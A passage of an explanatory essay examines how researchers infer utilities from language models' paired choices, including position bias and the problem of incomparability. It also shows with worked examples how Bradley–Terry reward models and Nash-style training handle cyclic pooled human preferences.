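Mazeika and colleagues' prompt didn't let the models answer "neither" or "I can't compare these", so the experiment couldn't directly detect pairs the models were unable to rank. Instead, the researchers used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. Larger models chose the same outcome more reliably, whichever order the two came in, and the researchers interpreted this as completeness emerging with scale. But in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people who had to choose also chose an answer for every pair, including the pairs they said they couldn't rank when they had that option.

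The researchers checked whether the wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed them inside long software-engineering texts. For GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This suggests that the overall ranking doesn't depend much on wording, but it is weaker evidence about close comparisons, because many of those could flip without much effect on a correlation across a wide range of outcomes.

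When a model had no clear favourite, it often gave the same letter even after the two options were swapped. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model uses "always A" to express indifference. They average the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and they found that this made the utilities fit much better. But a utility function gives an option the same number whether it is listed first or second, so it can't reproduce a habit of choosing the first option. Averaging removes that habit from the data, so the fit should improve whatever the cause.

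The example with the car doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability either, because $10,000 and $1,000 are such large changes. The graduate who couldn't choose between accounting and the cello would also have chosen accounting if the salary had tripled. Offering $3,100 would be a better test, because GPT-4o should take the money if it were exactly indifferent at $3,000. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500, that would look more like incomparability, or like a model that can't tell such sums apart. Researchers could also add a third answer, as Nielsen and Rigotti did, and see whether the model uses it for the same pairs.

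### A cycle that no score can fit

Developers face a similar problem when they pool many people's choices to train a chatbot. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the difference between the answers' scores. If answer A scores ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than B, the odds that a person prefers A are 2 to 1. If B also scores ln 2 higher than C, the odds multiply, so people should prefer A to C by 4 to 1.

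Mezzadri and Woodford observe that many prominent theories of choice allow for randomness but assume that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on a single value for each. They add that in many studies, a different process fits actual choices better.

Pooled preferences can break this assumption even when everyone is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

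- The first person ranks A above B, and B above C.
- The second ranks B above C, and C above A.
- The third ranks C above A, and A above B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

If developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall, and the best fit has to match that overall win rate. The reward model therefore predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although the true split is always 2 to 1.

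The result is worse if some pairs come up more often. The last column shows the best fit when developers collect ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair:

| | Actual share | Fit, equal numbers | Fit, mostly A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Prefer B to C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Prefer C to A | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The reward model now ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that most people prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C. The ranking changed because the developers changed how many times they asked each question, while everyone's opinions stayed the same.

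A cycle differs from a gap because every pair in it is ranked. The three people above can produce either. If we count one answer as better only when all three agree, no pair is ranked, so the group's preferences are incomplete but contain no cycle. If we go by majority, every pair is ranked and the preferences form a cycle. A multi-utility representation with one function per person describes the unanimous preferences but can't describe the majority ones, because any relation it represents is transitive.

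### Models that allow cycles

A model can represent a cycle if it is trained to read two answers together and predict which one people prefer, instead of scoring each answer separately. It can learn that people prefer C to A even if it has also learned that they prefer A to B and B to C. But finding the best of 100 answers may take up to 4,950 comparisons, while a reward model only has to compute 100 scores.

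A method that takes less computation gives each answer a position instead of a score. If A, B and C are spaced equally around a circle, the advantage of one answer over another can be set to 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The angle from A to B is 120 degrees, so A's advantage is 0.8 × 0.87 ≈ 0.69, which gives the correct odds of 2 to 1. The angles from B to C and from C to A are also 120 degrees, so the odds for those pairs are correct too. Each answer needs two numbers, its coordinates on the plane, because a single score cannot represent this cycle of preferences.

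Developers then need another definition of the best answer, because every answer in a cycle loses to another. *Nash-style training* treats the problem as a game between two copies of a chatbot. Both copies answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer people would prefer wins. The chatbot learns until neither copy could win more often by changing its strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against any fixed answer, this strategy wins with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, counting a tie as half a win. A chatbot that always answered A would lose two thirds of its contests to C.

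When there is a cycle, this seems fairer than picking a winner that depends on which pairs the developers happened to sample. It isn't always better than using scores. Suppose 100 people rank three answers like this:

| Ranking, best first | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 41 |
| A, C, B | 10 |
| B, C, A | 49 |

Answer A beats each of the other two by 51 to 49, so a chatbot with Nash-style training would always give A, even though 49 of the 100 people consider it the worst of the three. If each pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores put B first, because B wins 139 of its 200 comparisons and A wins only 102. Only 10 people rank B last. Many people would consider B the better answer for a chatbot that has to serve all 100.

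Both methods also lose the same information about which pairs people can't rank. A 50–50 split between two answers can mean that half the people prefer each one, that everyone finds them equally good, or that nobody can rank them and everyone picks at random. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to let people respond in more than two ways.
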